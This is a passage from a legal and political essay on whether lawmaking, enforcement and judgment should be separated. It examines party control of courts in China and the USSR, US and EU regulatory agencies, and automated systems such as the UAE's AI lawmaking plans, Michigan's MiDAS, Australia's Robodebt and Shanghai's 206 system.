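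Defenders can fairly say that the law improved on earlier practice, when party investigators detained members without any statutory authority. The commission also cannot convict anyone. It sends its cases to the procurators, who bring them to court, so accusation and judgment remain separate stages, though they are less separate than they look because the judge knows that the commission can investigate her too. The trustworthy-ruler test would remove this worry about pressure, but the suspect still cannot consult a lawyer while investigators build the case, which weakens his answer to the charge even if the investigators are honest.

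### The Hong Kong dispute of 2020

The distinction between dividing work and dividing power became the subject of a public dispute in Hong Kong, which kept its common law courts when Britain handed it to China in 1997. In August 2020 publishers removed references to the separation of powers from school textbooks after a government review. The education secretary, Kevin Yeung, said Hong Kong had no such separation. The chief executive, Carrie Lam, agreed on 1 September. She said the three branches had different jobs and could check one another, but the system was executive-led and the branches answered to the central government through her.

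The Hong Kong Bar Association replied that the Basic Law, the territory's constitutional document, gives the three powers to three different bodies and guarantees independent courts. Case law supported the Association, since the Court of Final Appeal had relied on the separation of powers in 2014 when it declined to interfere in how the legislature ran its debates. Beijing's offices for Hong Kong affairs supported Lam and could cite Deng, who had told the drafters of the Basic Law in April 1987 that copying a Western separation of three powers would not suit the territory.

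Much of this dispute was about a phrase, as Marshall would have predicted. Both sides agreed that different bodies make laws, administer them and judge cases, and that judges should decide cases independently. They disagreed about whether any authority stands above all three bodies. This matters to litigants because the Standing Committee in Beijing, which makes national law, also has the final power to interpret the Basic Law.

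The Standing Committee used this power during a court case in November 2016. Two newly elected legislators had altered their oaths of office in protest, and the government asked a court to disqualify them. The judge heard the arguments on 3 November. Four days later, before he had ruled, the Standing Committee issued an interpretation of the article on oaths that left the legislators little chance of keeping their seats. The judge disqualified them on 15 November and said he would have reached the same result without the interpretation.

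If he was right, the interpretation did not change the outcome, which makes the case unusually close to the trustworthy-ruler test. The legislators still had a complaint, because a body that had not heard their arguments about what the law meant announced its meaning before the judge could rule. By contrast, when the Standing Committee overrode a ruling on the right to live in Hong Kong in 1999, it let the people who had already won their cases keep their judgments, as the Basic Law requires and as Waldron would want a lawmaker to do.

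### Can law under a directing party reach people in stages?

A single party can direct the state without undermining every one of Waldron's stages. Suppose the party committee decides that the town should clean up its markets, and the council then debates the seal rule, adopts it and posts it. The committee has proposed a general policy, much as a governing party does in a parliamentary system. The trader can still read the rule, buy a seal, or argue before the panel. But the council's debate will be poor if nobody may oppose the proposal.

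Problems arise when the political-legal committee, the party body that coordinates police, procurators and courts, also takes a view on an individual case. In 1999 police in Henan province arrested a farmer, Zhao Zuohai, for murdering a neighbour who had disappeared. Procurators sent the case back because the evidence was weak. In 2002 the local committee pressed for a prosecution, and the court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence. In 2010 the neighbour came home alive. Under the division of work, the procurators had rightly refused to proceed, but the unity of power allowed the committee to override them.

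If Zhao had been guilty, there would have been no miscarriage of justice. But his trial would still have been flawed, because telephone justice is a fault even when the caller is wise.

Party leaders have recognised the problem. In 2013 the central political-legal commission told local committees not to coordinate cases in which the facts were unclear or the evidence was insufficient, and rules issued in 2015 require court staff to record officials' attempts to interfere. That year Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, called the question of whether the party or the law is greater a trap, but said that whether any particular official is above the law is a real question, and that the answer must be no. The legal scholars Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg argue that Chinese courts have gained authority and professional standing under Xi, even as he has concentrated political power. A trader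 in a dispute with a corrupt local official is probably better off than he would have been twenty years ago.

These reforms protect the courts from individual officials and from improper interference, but not from the party as a whole. The underlying principle, which Vyshinskii stated in 1935, is that the law must give way when its formal commands conflict with party policy. *The Bolshevik experience*, a chapter on Soviet legal history, opens with his statement. China's constitution, by contrast, requires all parties to obey the law, but it provides no body that could find the Communist Party in violation.

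The Peking University law professor Jiang Shigong defends this arrangement. He argues that every country has an unwritten constitution alongside its written one and that China's includes party leadership, so critics are wrong to treat the party as an intruder in the legal system. He is right that nobody can describe Chinese government from the written text alone. But calling the party's direction constitutional does not give the trader notice of it. Some party instructions are internal documents that the trader is not allowed to read, so he cannot apply them to his own conduct.

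Soviet law had a related weakness. In *Vyshinskii on Proletarian Justice*, Vyshinskii says that Soviet courts accepted from the start that judges should be guided by their "socialist legal consciousness". A trader can check his scale against a posted rule, but not against a judge's sense of what socialism needs. Article 58 of the 1977 constitution formally let citizens complain to a court about officials who acted illegally, although the statute setting out the procedure came only in 1987. *An Analysis of the 1977 USSR Constitution* (1979) explains that the constitution protected only "constructive" criticism of the state, and granted free speech for the purpose of strengthening the socialist system. The trader might therefore show that an inspector had broken the seal rule, but it was risky for him to say publicly that the rule was bad.

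By November 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was speaking favourably of "checks and balances", and Soviet lawyers were debating how to build a socialist state under law. Some thought it would take ten or fifteen years, but the Soviet Union dissolved three years later.

A modern defender could drop the show trials, quotas and secret instructions, and ask us to imagine a party as wise and honest as its programme claims. This party sets only general policy unless it is certain about a case, and then it is always right. The trader gets notice, a hearing and a correct decision. But Reisner wanted courts joined to the government by "an identity of purpose", and in a state built on that idea, the panel has no authority to agree with the trader once the party has made up its mind. Separate offices and staff, and even shared case software, which Shanghai's police, procurators and courts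 have used, would not change this, because the trader would still be putting his case to the authority that had already decided it.

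## Agencies that write rules, prosecute and judge

Companies in democracies also argue their cases before the authorities that accused them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with unfair competition and consumer fraud, writes rules, brings charges under them and decides the cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does the same for financial markets. These agencies resemble the market official more closely than any parliament does, and American courts have accepted them for decades.

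### How the FTC decides a case

Suppose a company advertises kitchen scales as "accurate to the gram", and they are not. The FTC could deal with it like this:

1. Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the FTC writes a rule saying what that means for scales.
2. FTC staff investigate the company.
3. The commissioners, of whom there are five when no seat is vacant, vote to issue a complaint if they have reason to believe the company broke the law.
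4. Staff lawyers and the company argue the case before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but hears evidence much as a trial judge would.
5. The judge gives a decision.
6. The commissioners review it, looking at the facts and the law afresh, and can overrule the judge.
7. The company can ask a federal appeals court to set aside the commissioners' order, but the court will accept their findings of fact if there is substantial evidence for them.

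The commissioners therefore write the rule, approve the charge and decide the case. They can also skip the in-house hearing and sue the company in court. The majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) pointed out that the FTC can sometimes make a company obey an order, under threat of fines, before any court has considered it.

### The walls inside an agency

Before 1946, some agencies did not assign prosecuting and judging to different employees. In a deportation hearing, one immigration inspector might question the witnesses, present the government's evidence, add a new charge, and then draft the findings and the proposed order. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 was meant to reduce such combinations of roles. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court held that these hearings went against the act's purpose. Congress exempted deportation hearings from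 the act a few months later.

The act's main rules for separating these functions within an agency are in section 554(d), reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 554*. The official who hears the evidence may not discuss disputed facts with anyone unless all the parties can take part, and may not work under an investigator or prosecutor. Anyone who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or a factually related one, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. Under these rules, the inspector who fined the market trader could testify at his appeal but could not help the panel write its decision.

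These rules apply only where a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. They exempt some licensing and rate-setting cases and, more importantly, the agency's own members. The commissioners can therefore approve a complaint and later rule on it, although their staff may not do both.

Some agencies separate the work further. According to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015), in Minnesota licensing cases one state lawyer commonly represents the agency's staff while another advises the board that will decide the case. But this separation does not protect an in-house judge's decision from the agency's leaders. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative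 law judge ruled for the company. The commission vacated the ruling, so that other companies could not rely on it, and then dropped the case. The foundation represented Leachco, so this is one side's account.

### Withrow v. Larkin

Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. In 1973 Wisconsin's medical board, made up of practising physicians, investigated whether he had worked under a false name, shared fees illegally and let an unlicensed doctor operate. He and his lawyer could attend the board's closed hearing but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then planned a second hearing, with full argument, to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal court stopped the second hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

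In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that combining investigation and adjudication does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Court presumed that officials who judge cases are honest, and to overcome that presumption Larkin had to show that the combination created too great a risk of bias, on a realistic view of "psychological tendencies and human weakness".

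The justices said the case differed from an earlier one in which a judge had heard witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. That judge had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which the accused could not challenge. Larkin's lawyer, by contrast, knew what evidence the board had heard. Apparently, an employee had gathered that evidence and a state lawyer had presented it, but the justices said their decision did not depend on this.

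The justices also compared the board to a judge who finds enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial. The comparison is only partly convincing. It shows that someone can think a charge deserves a hearing without having decided it is true. But a judge issues a warrant at someone else's request, while a board that picks its own targets has more reason to want its charges to succeed.

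The Court in *Withrow* treated the problem purely as one of bias, so the ruling belongs to the protective case for separation. On this reasoning, Locke's complaint that the subject has nobody else to appeal to would not have helped Larkin. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that a later ruling, *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), raises doubts about part of the combination of roles. A prosecutor had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams and, decades later, sat as a judge in his case. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process. Commissioners who vote to charge a company and then judge it seem in a similar position, but the Court did not discuss agencies in *Williams*.

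### SEC v. Jarkesy

The SEC accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two hedge funds. It chose to bring the case before its own judge, found against him and fined him and his firm $300,000. Until Congress widened the SEC's in-house powers in 2010, the agency had to go to court to get this kind of penalty against someone who was not registered with it.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that George Jarkesy was entitled to a jury trial on the SEC's fraud charge. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in the kinds of suits that English common law courts heard. The majority reasoned that the charge closely resembled a common law fraud claim, and that only those courts could impose a fine meant to punish.

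The right to a jury gave Jarkesy a protection that section 554(d) could not, since jurors do not work for the SEC and its commissioners cannot overrule them. But the decision rests on legal history and does not establish a general rule that accusers may not judge. Agencies can still decide many other cases themselves. For instance, *Jarkesy* left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed fines for breaches of workplace safety rules without a jury.

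### Trump v. Slaughter and the end of independent commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

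The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it for him. Chief Justice Roberts added that voters can then tell whom to blame. In the terms used for the market official, however, writing a general rule is still legislation and deciding a company's case is still adjudication, whichever branch does them. Classifying all three jobs as executive under the Constitution does not show that they require the same kind of attention.

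The ruling is likely to end the independence of many agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the justices upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. They did not decide whether officials such as Tax Court judges keep their protection.

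The FTC combines the three functions as much as it did before the ruling, but power is divided differently because one person can now influence everything the commissioners do. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned, "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white." He imagined a business that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a hostile rule from a second and an in-house case at a third. Justice Sotomayor's dissent noted that requiring members from both parties means little if the president can fire everyone from the opposing party.

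Section 554(d) remains law, and the Congressional Research Service thinks Congress can still prescribe procedures, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve agency actions. But it is unclear how well the separation between prosecutors and judges within agencies will hold. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. If the president could dismiss an administrative law judge over a ruling, the judge would still not take orders from the prosecutor, but both would have reason to fear dismissal by the president.

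### The European Commission and the Menarini judgment

In competition cases, the European Commission separates prosecuting from judging less than the FTC does, because it has no in-house judge. Its staff investigate a company and send it a list of objections. The company can reply in writing and at a hearing, where an official protects its procedural rights but does not decide the case. The commissioners then decide the case together and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. They also adopt some general competition rules, such as those exempting whole categories of agreement from the ban on cartels.

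A company fined by the European Commission can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Intel challenged the €1.06 billion fine it received in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips, and the court annulled the fine in 2022.

The leading judgment on whether such an arrangement is fair is *Menarini* (2011), from the European Court of Human Rights. Italy's competition authority had fined the company Menarini €6 million for fixing the price of diabetes tests. The court held that the fine was severe enough to count as criminal, so the company had a right to an independent tribunal. The authority was not one, but the court found no violation because the Italian courts that reviewed the fine could examine the facts and the law and change the penalty. One judge dissented, arguing that the Italian courts had not really reviewed the authority's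 technical judgments. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that judicial review of the European Commission's fines was thorough enough.

*Menarini* is more demanding than *Withrow* because it applies whether or not the officials were biased. It requires that a company be able to take its case from the authority to another body with the power to decide it again.

### Do agencies win more often before their own judges?

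In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that since October 2010 the SEC had won against about 90% of defendants in contested cases before its own judges, compared with 69% in federal court. Critics of the agency, including Justice Gorsuch in *Jarkesy*, cite these figures as a sign of unfairness.

But the SEC chose where to bring each case. Suppose in-house judges and courts are equally fair, and both find for the SEC in 95% of strong cases and 50% of weak ones. If nine in ten in-house cases are strong but only four in ten court cases are, the SEC will win about 90% of the time in-house and 68% in court. The gap the *Journal* found could therefore appear without any bias. It could also understate any bias, since defendants who expect to lose in-house may settle, and settled cases do not count as contested. The law professor Urska Velikonja examined several years of SEC cases in *Are the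 SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017) and found no robust link between where a case was heard and who won it.

Evidence from the FTC avoids part of this problem because two decision-makers considered the same cases. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, said in 2015 that for nearly twenty years the commissioners had sided with their staff in every in-house case appealed to them, even when the administrative law judge had ruled against the staff. The strength of the cases cannot explain these reversals, since the judge had heard the same evidence. But the number of cases was small, and the pattern does not show whether the judge or the commissioners were right.

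In an earlier paper, Wright and Angela Diveley compared the FTC's antitrust decisions with those of ordinary federal judges, using appeals and reversals as a measure of quality, and found that the FTC did worse. They called the evidence preliminary. Appeals are also an imperfect measure because losing parties do not choose at random which decisions to challenge.

### What makes these agencies acceptable?

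People tolerate such agencies for at least three reasons: outside courts review their decisions, the legislature can change their powers, and different people inside them do each job. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum compares an AI system that makes and applies rules to an agency of this kind, so it matters which of these reasons justifies combining the powers.

The legislature's power best justifies the agencies' rule-writing. If voters dislike the FTC's rule about scales, their representatives can replace it, so the public keeps some control over the rules it lives under. But Gorsuch points out that a simple majority of Congress can give power to an agency, while taking it back may require enough votes to override the president's veto. The legislature's power also doesn't help a company that already faces a charge, because Congress could rescue it only by passing a law about its case. Such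 a law would share the fault of a bill of attainder, since the legislature would be deciding a single case, though in the company's favor.

Outside review is the most important safeguard for the person facing the charge. The European Commission has no in-house judge, and courts accept this because they can review its fines. If an agency kept its prosecutors and judges separate but nobody outside could set aside its decisions, the commissioners who brought the charge would have the last word on it. Outside review also has some value under the trustworthy-ruler test. It answers Locke's complaint because a company that thinks an honest agency has misread the rule can put its argument to someone who did not write the rule or bring the charge.

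Court review cannot supply everything Waldron wants, however. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed the SEC to announce a new principle while deciding a case instead of writing a general rule first. Judges reviewed the decision, but the people it affected had no rule to follow when they acted. To prevent this, the agency needs the distinct rule-making stage that Waldron asks for.

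Many people also never reach a court. Intel could afford to contest a billion-euro fine for thirteen years, but a trader fined €200 would spend more than that on a lawyer's first letter, so the agency's own hearing is probably the only one he will get. Whether that hearing is fair depends mostly on how well the agency separates its prosecutors from its judges, even though the possibility of going to court is what justifies letting the agency judge him at all.

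## Automated public systems that link lawmaking, enforcement and judgment

Someone who faces a small fine usually gets only the agency's own procedure, and governments have begun to automate parts of it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan, which would connect the drafting of laws, their enforcement and the courts' rulings, but most of it does not exist yet. Much cruder programs in Michigan and Australia have already shown what can go wrong when the same software accuses people and decides against them.

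### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the UAE cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to oversee the use of AI in writing and revising laws. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the government planned to combine a database of laws with court judgments and information from public services, and to track how laws affect society. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, the system would recommend reforms and make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

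A month later, cabinet officials presented the plan to more than 120 government leaders. According to the official account, UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the system's main elements include "monitoring and immediately enforcing" laws through direct links to government databases. The account also states that human legislators will approve and issue all regulations, but this does not settle who would decide that somebody had broken a law before the system enforced it.

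The UAE cabinet's General Secretariat published a white paper in January 2026, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Its main proposal is a "digital twin" of the country's whole body of law. Engineers normally use the term for a computer model that is kept in step with a machine so that they can test changes on the model. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* quotes the white paper's description of the twin as "a real-time, virtual mirror" of the regulatory system, including case law. The twin would find gaps and conflicts, draft legislation for people to review, and measure a new law's effects. It would also be "linked to enforcement and judicial application mechanisms", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026).

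A system that links lawmakers to the courts could send information in either direction. Suppose an appeals panel keeps clearing traders whose scales only weigh deliveries. If the system reports this to the people who draft the seal rule, they can write a better rule for next year, and no trader has any reason to object. But if the system told the panel what the drafters meant by "every scale on a stall", it would be doing what the market official did when she decided an appeal based on what she remembered intending the rule to mean.

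The white paper says that humans will remain the decision-makers at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister in charge of the project, went further on a World Economic Forum panel in January 2026, saying that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (WAM, the state news agency, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Human control protects people against a machine with the last word, but it does not separate lawmaking, enforcement and judgment, because those humans could all belong to one institution. The cabinet already drafts most federal laws and directs the ministries that carry them out, and the Federal National Council, the UAE's partly elected assembly, can advise on bills but cannot block them.

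In April 2026 the UAE government set a two-year target for moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself instead of only answering questions. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, describing its purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said the government would judge ministers partly on how fast they adopted agentic AI. A minister who insists on checking the system's decisions may therefore look slow, which gives her a reason not to use the authority the white paper reserves for her.

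The table shows how much of the programme was running by November 2026.

| Part of the programme | Functions involved | Who has the last word | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory intelligence system | Drafting laws, following their enforcement, linking them to court rulings | Human legislators, at least for new laws | In development |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Reviewing legislation and policy, monitoring how officials carry out decisions | Ministers, who receive its recommendations | Unveiled in September 2026 |
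| Federal agentic AI programme | Execution, through public services and internal operations | Unclear for routine decisions | Strategy and shared platform approved |
| Abu Dhabi's machine-readable rules | Turning written policy into automated checks and applying them | Officials | One pilot running, for food imports |

Al Hammadi said in a November speech that the government hoped to offer the regulatory intelligence system to public bodies the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The 70% figure is therefore still a forecast. The agentic AI strategy likewise sets goals, such as at least halving the time government operations take, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports.

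The Cabinet AI Advisor is the most visible example of a system that links lawmaking and enforcement. Its 32 AI assistants analyse legislation, recommend decisions to ministers and monitor how officials implement them, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The advisor does not decide cases, and its combination of functions is not alarming in itself, because a parliamentary cabinet also proposes laws and supervises their execution.

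Only the part in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, applies rules to individual applications. The emirate's government and OpenAI convert written policies into checks that an AI system can run. When somebody applies to import food, the system compares the application with the rules and links its result to the clause that produced it. An importer whose application fails can at least see which clause to dispute. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) lists construction permits, business licences and procurement among the planned uses.

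Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* reports that the system can process routine cases autonomously at any hour, while officials keep responsibility for final decisions. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "responsibility" means setting standards and reviewing difficult cases. The government also says the system is not meant to decide alone where a case materially affects someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This safeguard will depend heavily on who sorts the cases, because a permit that is routine to the office issuing it may be essential to a trader's business.

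Al Hammadi seems aware of this. In her November speech she imagined an AI agent issuing a trade licence, and said the applicant must be able to find out which body is responsible and object to a mistaken or biased decision. She did not settle who should hear the objection. If the body that runs the agent also hears the objection, the applicant is in the same position as someone appearing before the market official.

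### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Besides handling benefit claims, the program looked for fraud, in roughly these steps:

1. It compared what a claimant had reported with records from employers and other agencies.
2. If the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information but often did not explain what had raised the suspicion.
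3. The claimant had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended.
4. If the claimant did not answer, or the program found the answer inadequate, it recorded a finding of fraud.
5. The agency demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

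The first step, inspection, is an executive function. The fourth is adjudication, which is demanding here because fraud requires an intention to deceive. MiDAS inferred that intention from a mismatch between two records and the claimant's failure to answer a question they might never have seen.

Between October 2013 and September 2015, MiDAS made about 40,000 findings of fraud without any human involvement. When the agency reviewed them, it found that about 85% were wrong. Employees played some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the figures do not show exactly how much the employees helped. Still, the 44% error rate suggests that putting a person somewhere in the process is a weak guarantee of accuracy, which matters for any government that promises human oversight.

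People could appeal to an independent judge, whose decision was legally final. In practice the program's decision often stood, because the deadline to appeal was 30 days and someone who had not seen the notice could easily miss it. Their first sign of trouble might be a missing tax refund, and by then the state had accused, judged and punished them without hearing from them.

Michigan later refunded about $21 million. It also changed its law so that an employee has to examine the facts before a finding of fraud, and a discrepancy identified by a computer is not enough. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

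### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, merged accusation with judgment and also changed the rule for assessing income. Under Australian welfare law, many benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office held annual figures. From 2015, the Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every two-week period.

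Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The program counts A$500 as her income in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and calculates a debt. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary, which is seldom true of people who move in and out of benefits.

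The department had previously done more to obtain payroll records from employers. Under Robodebt, it asked the people it suspected to prove their earnings, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, it kept the averaged figure. People whose former employers had closed could do little to change it. Early letters also omitted the number of the dedicated helpline.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

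Parliament had never said that an average was enough to prove a debt. In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned that the method was probably unlawful. Officials built it into the program anyway, in effect replacing Parliament's rule with one of their own that nobody had debated.

In Australia, a tribunal separate from the welfare department heard welfare appeals. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each ruling therefore helped only one person, and the program kept sending the same kind of demand to thousands of others. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that such a debt was unlawful.

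Robodebt therefore complicates the claim that outside review makes it acceptable for an agency to judge its own cases. Even an independent tribunal that rules correctly can achieve little if the agency treats each ruling as an exception and does not change the code.

### Hildebrandt on rules that carry themselves out

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has an explanation of why such systems tend to merge the three functions. In *Code-driven Law* (2020), she discusses legal rules that someone has written as computer code. Her argument can be put like this:

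1. A law written in ordinary language does nothing until somebody interprets it.
2. This leaves room for a citizen to act on her own reading, for an official to decide whether to enforce the law, and for a judge to hear arguments about what it means.
3. Self-executing code leaves no such room, because the programmer fixes its meaning in advance and the program then applies it and imposes the result.
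4. Therefore whoever writes self-executing code makes the rule, carries it out and judges cases under it, all at once.

Imagine that the town connects every scale in the market to a network and replaces the seal rule with a program:

```
if scale.location == "stall" and scale.seal_year < current_year:
    deduct(owner.account, 200)
```

The first line contains both the rule and a ruling on the trader's appeal, because it counts any scale on a stall, whatever he uses it for. A programmer therefore decided his case in December, without knowing it would arise. When the program runs in January, the first line records a breach and the second takes €200 from his account. He could explain that no customer buys by this scale, but the program has no variable for what a scale is for, so his explanation cannot affect the result.

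The town could improve its program so that it sends the trader a notice and waits for a panel's decision before deducting anything. Hildebrandt's argument would then no longer apply, because the code would not be executing itself. Her conclusion that code merges lawmaking, enforcement and judgment therefore holds only for code that goes from rule to penalty without stopping. Stopping for a decision, however, takes time and money that governments hope to save through automation.

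Even if the trader could sue for a refund, the penalty would come before the hearing, and he would have to start the case himself, as people had to do in Michigan and Australia.

Part of the argument also depends on older technology. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed conditions, but a language model can read the trader's explanation and respond to it. This weakens the third premise, because the programmer no longer has to settle every question of meaning in advance. However, the model's ability to respond does not by itself give the trader a judge independent of the rule's author.

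### Shanghai's 206 system

Software can also connect accusation and judgment without deciding anything. Shanghai's police, prosecutors and courts, for example, all use a system for criminal cases called 206. The city's courts developed it with the AI company iFlytek after the Communist Party's central political-legal commission asked Shanghai to build it on 6 February 2017.

The system stores standards for the evidence a given crime requires. In a murder case, for example, it might check for proof of the victim's identity and whether the confession matches the forensic report. The police upload their file, and the system flags gaps and contradictions before the case goes to the prosecutors and then to the court. In January 2019 a Shanghai court used the system during a murder and robbery trial to display evidence on screens as the lawyers and judge referred to it.

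Unlike most of the UAE's programme, the 206 system is in use, and officials still make the decisions. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not replace them, and that judges remain responsible for their judgments.

It was meant to prevent wrongful convictions, and it could prevent some. Prosecutors thought the evidence against Zhao Zuohai was weak, but the local party committee pressed them to go ahead. A recorded warning that the victim's identity was unproven would have been harder to ignore.

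The drawback is that the three bodies no longer look at the evidence in different ways. Police want to know whether a file is complete enough to send on, while a judge should ask whether the evidence in it is true. A complete file can still contain a false confession, but a judge who sees that a case has passed every check at two earlier stages may take completeness for proof. This is a milder problem than a call from a party official, because nobody is telling her what to decide. Waldron's idea of integrity still applies, since the standards of an investigation may be shaping the work of a court.

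### Language models that draft American rules

In the United States, agencies have also used language models in rulemaking. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, had an AI tool for identifying regulations to abolish, with the aim of removing about half of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, though an employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places.

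*ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. A draft might take minutes instead of months. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect, only good enough.

These tools do not by themselves combine lawmaking, enforcement and judgment. Officials have to adopt each rule, the White House reviews the important ones, the public can usually comment, and courts can strike a rule down. But many of the agencies that use these tools also enforce their rules and decide cases, so a model can draft rules for a body that already performs all three functions.

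The legislative stage depends on people debating a text before it binds anyone. Using a model to draft the text need not damage this stage, since legislators rarely write their own bills. But an agency that produces drafts faster than outsiders can read them makes debate harder. If it also uses a model to summarise the public's comments, the trader's point about delivery scales may never reach a person who could act on it.

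### Rozenshtein's unitary artificial executive

The president could use the same technology to direct these agencies. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four extend what a president can do, and the fifth concerns his control over the people who carry out his decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern while working in the Justice Department.

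The fifth argument starts from the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president is entitled to control everyone who uses executive power. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The main limit on a president's control has been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees.
2. Developers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts to predict what he would want on any subject.
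3. Agencies could pass every memo and recommendation through this model and correct whatever did not match.
4. The president's preferences would then govern decisions that he had never heard of.

Rozenshtein says that presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and have left the rest to officials. With such a model, a president could have an "opinion" on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. His staff could keep the model accurate by occasionally showing him a few of its decisions.

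As evidence that this is feasible, he cites DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new conditions or resign. The example shows that the government can monitor its staff by machine, but not that anyone has built the model in the second premise. He presents that model as a forecast, though he says building it requires no new technology.

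The second premise is also weak because the president may have no preference to predict on a subject he has never considered, so officials would be obeying a guess. Whoever trained the model and chose its examples would strongly influence that guess. A few of the president's staff, or a contractor, might then centrally control the executive in his name.

Rozenshtein also argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning seems to support this kind of control. If the president should direct the executive because the whole nation elects him, then a system that aligns every decision with his wishes looks like perfect accountability. Rozenshtein considers this result absurd and a reason to doubt the theory. Eight months after his lecture, the Court removed one legal limit on that control in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

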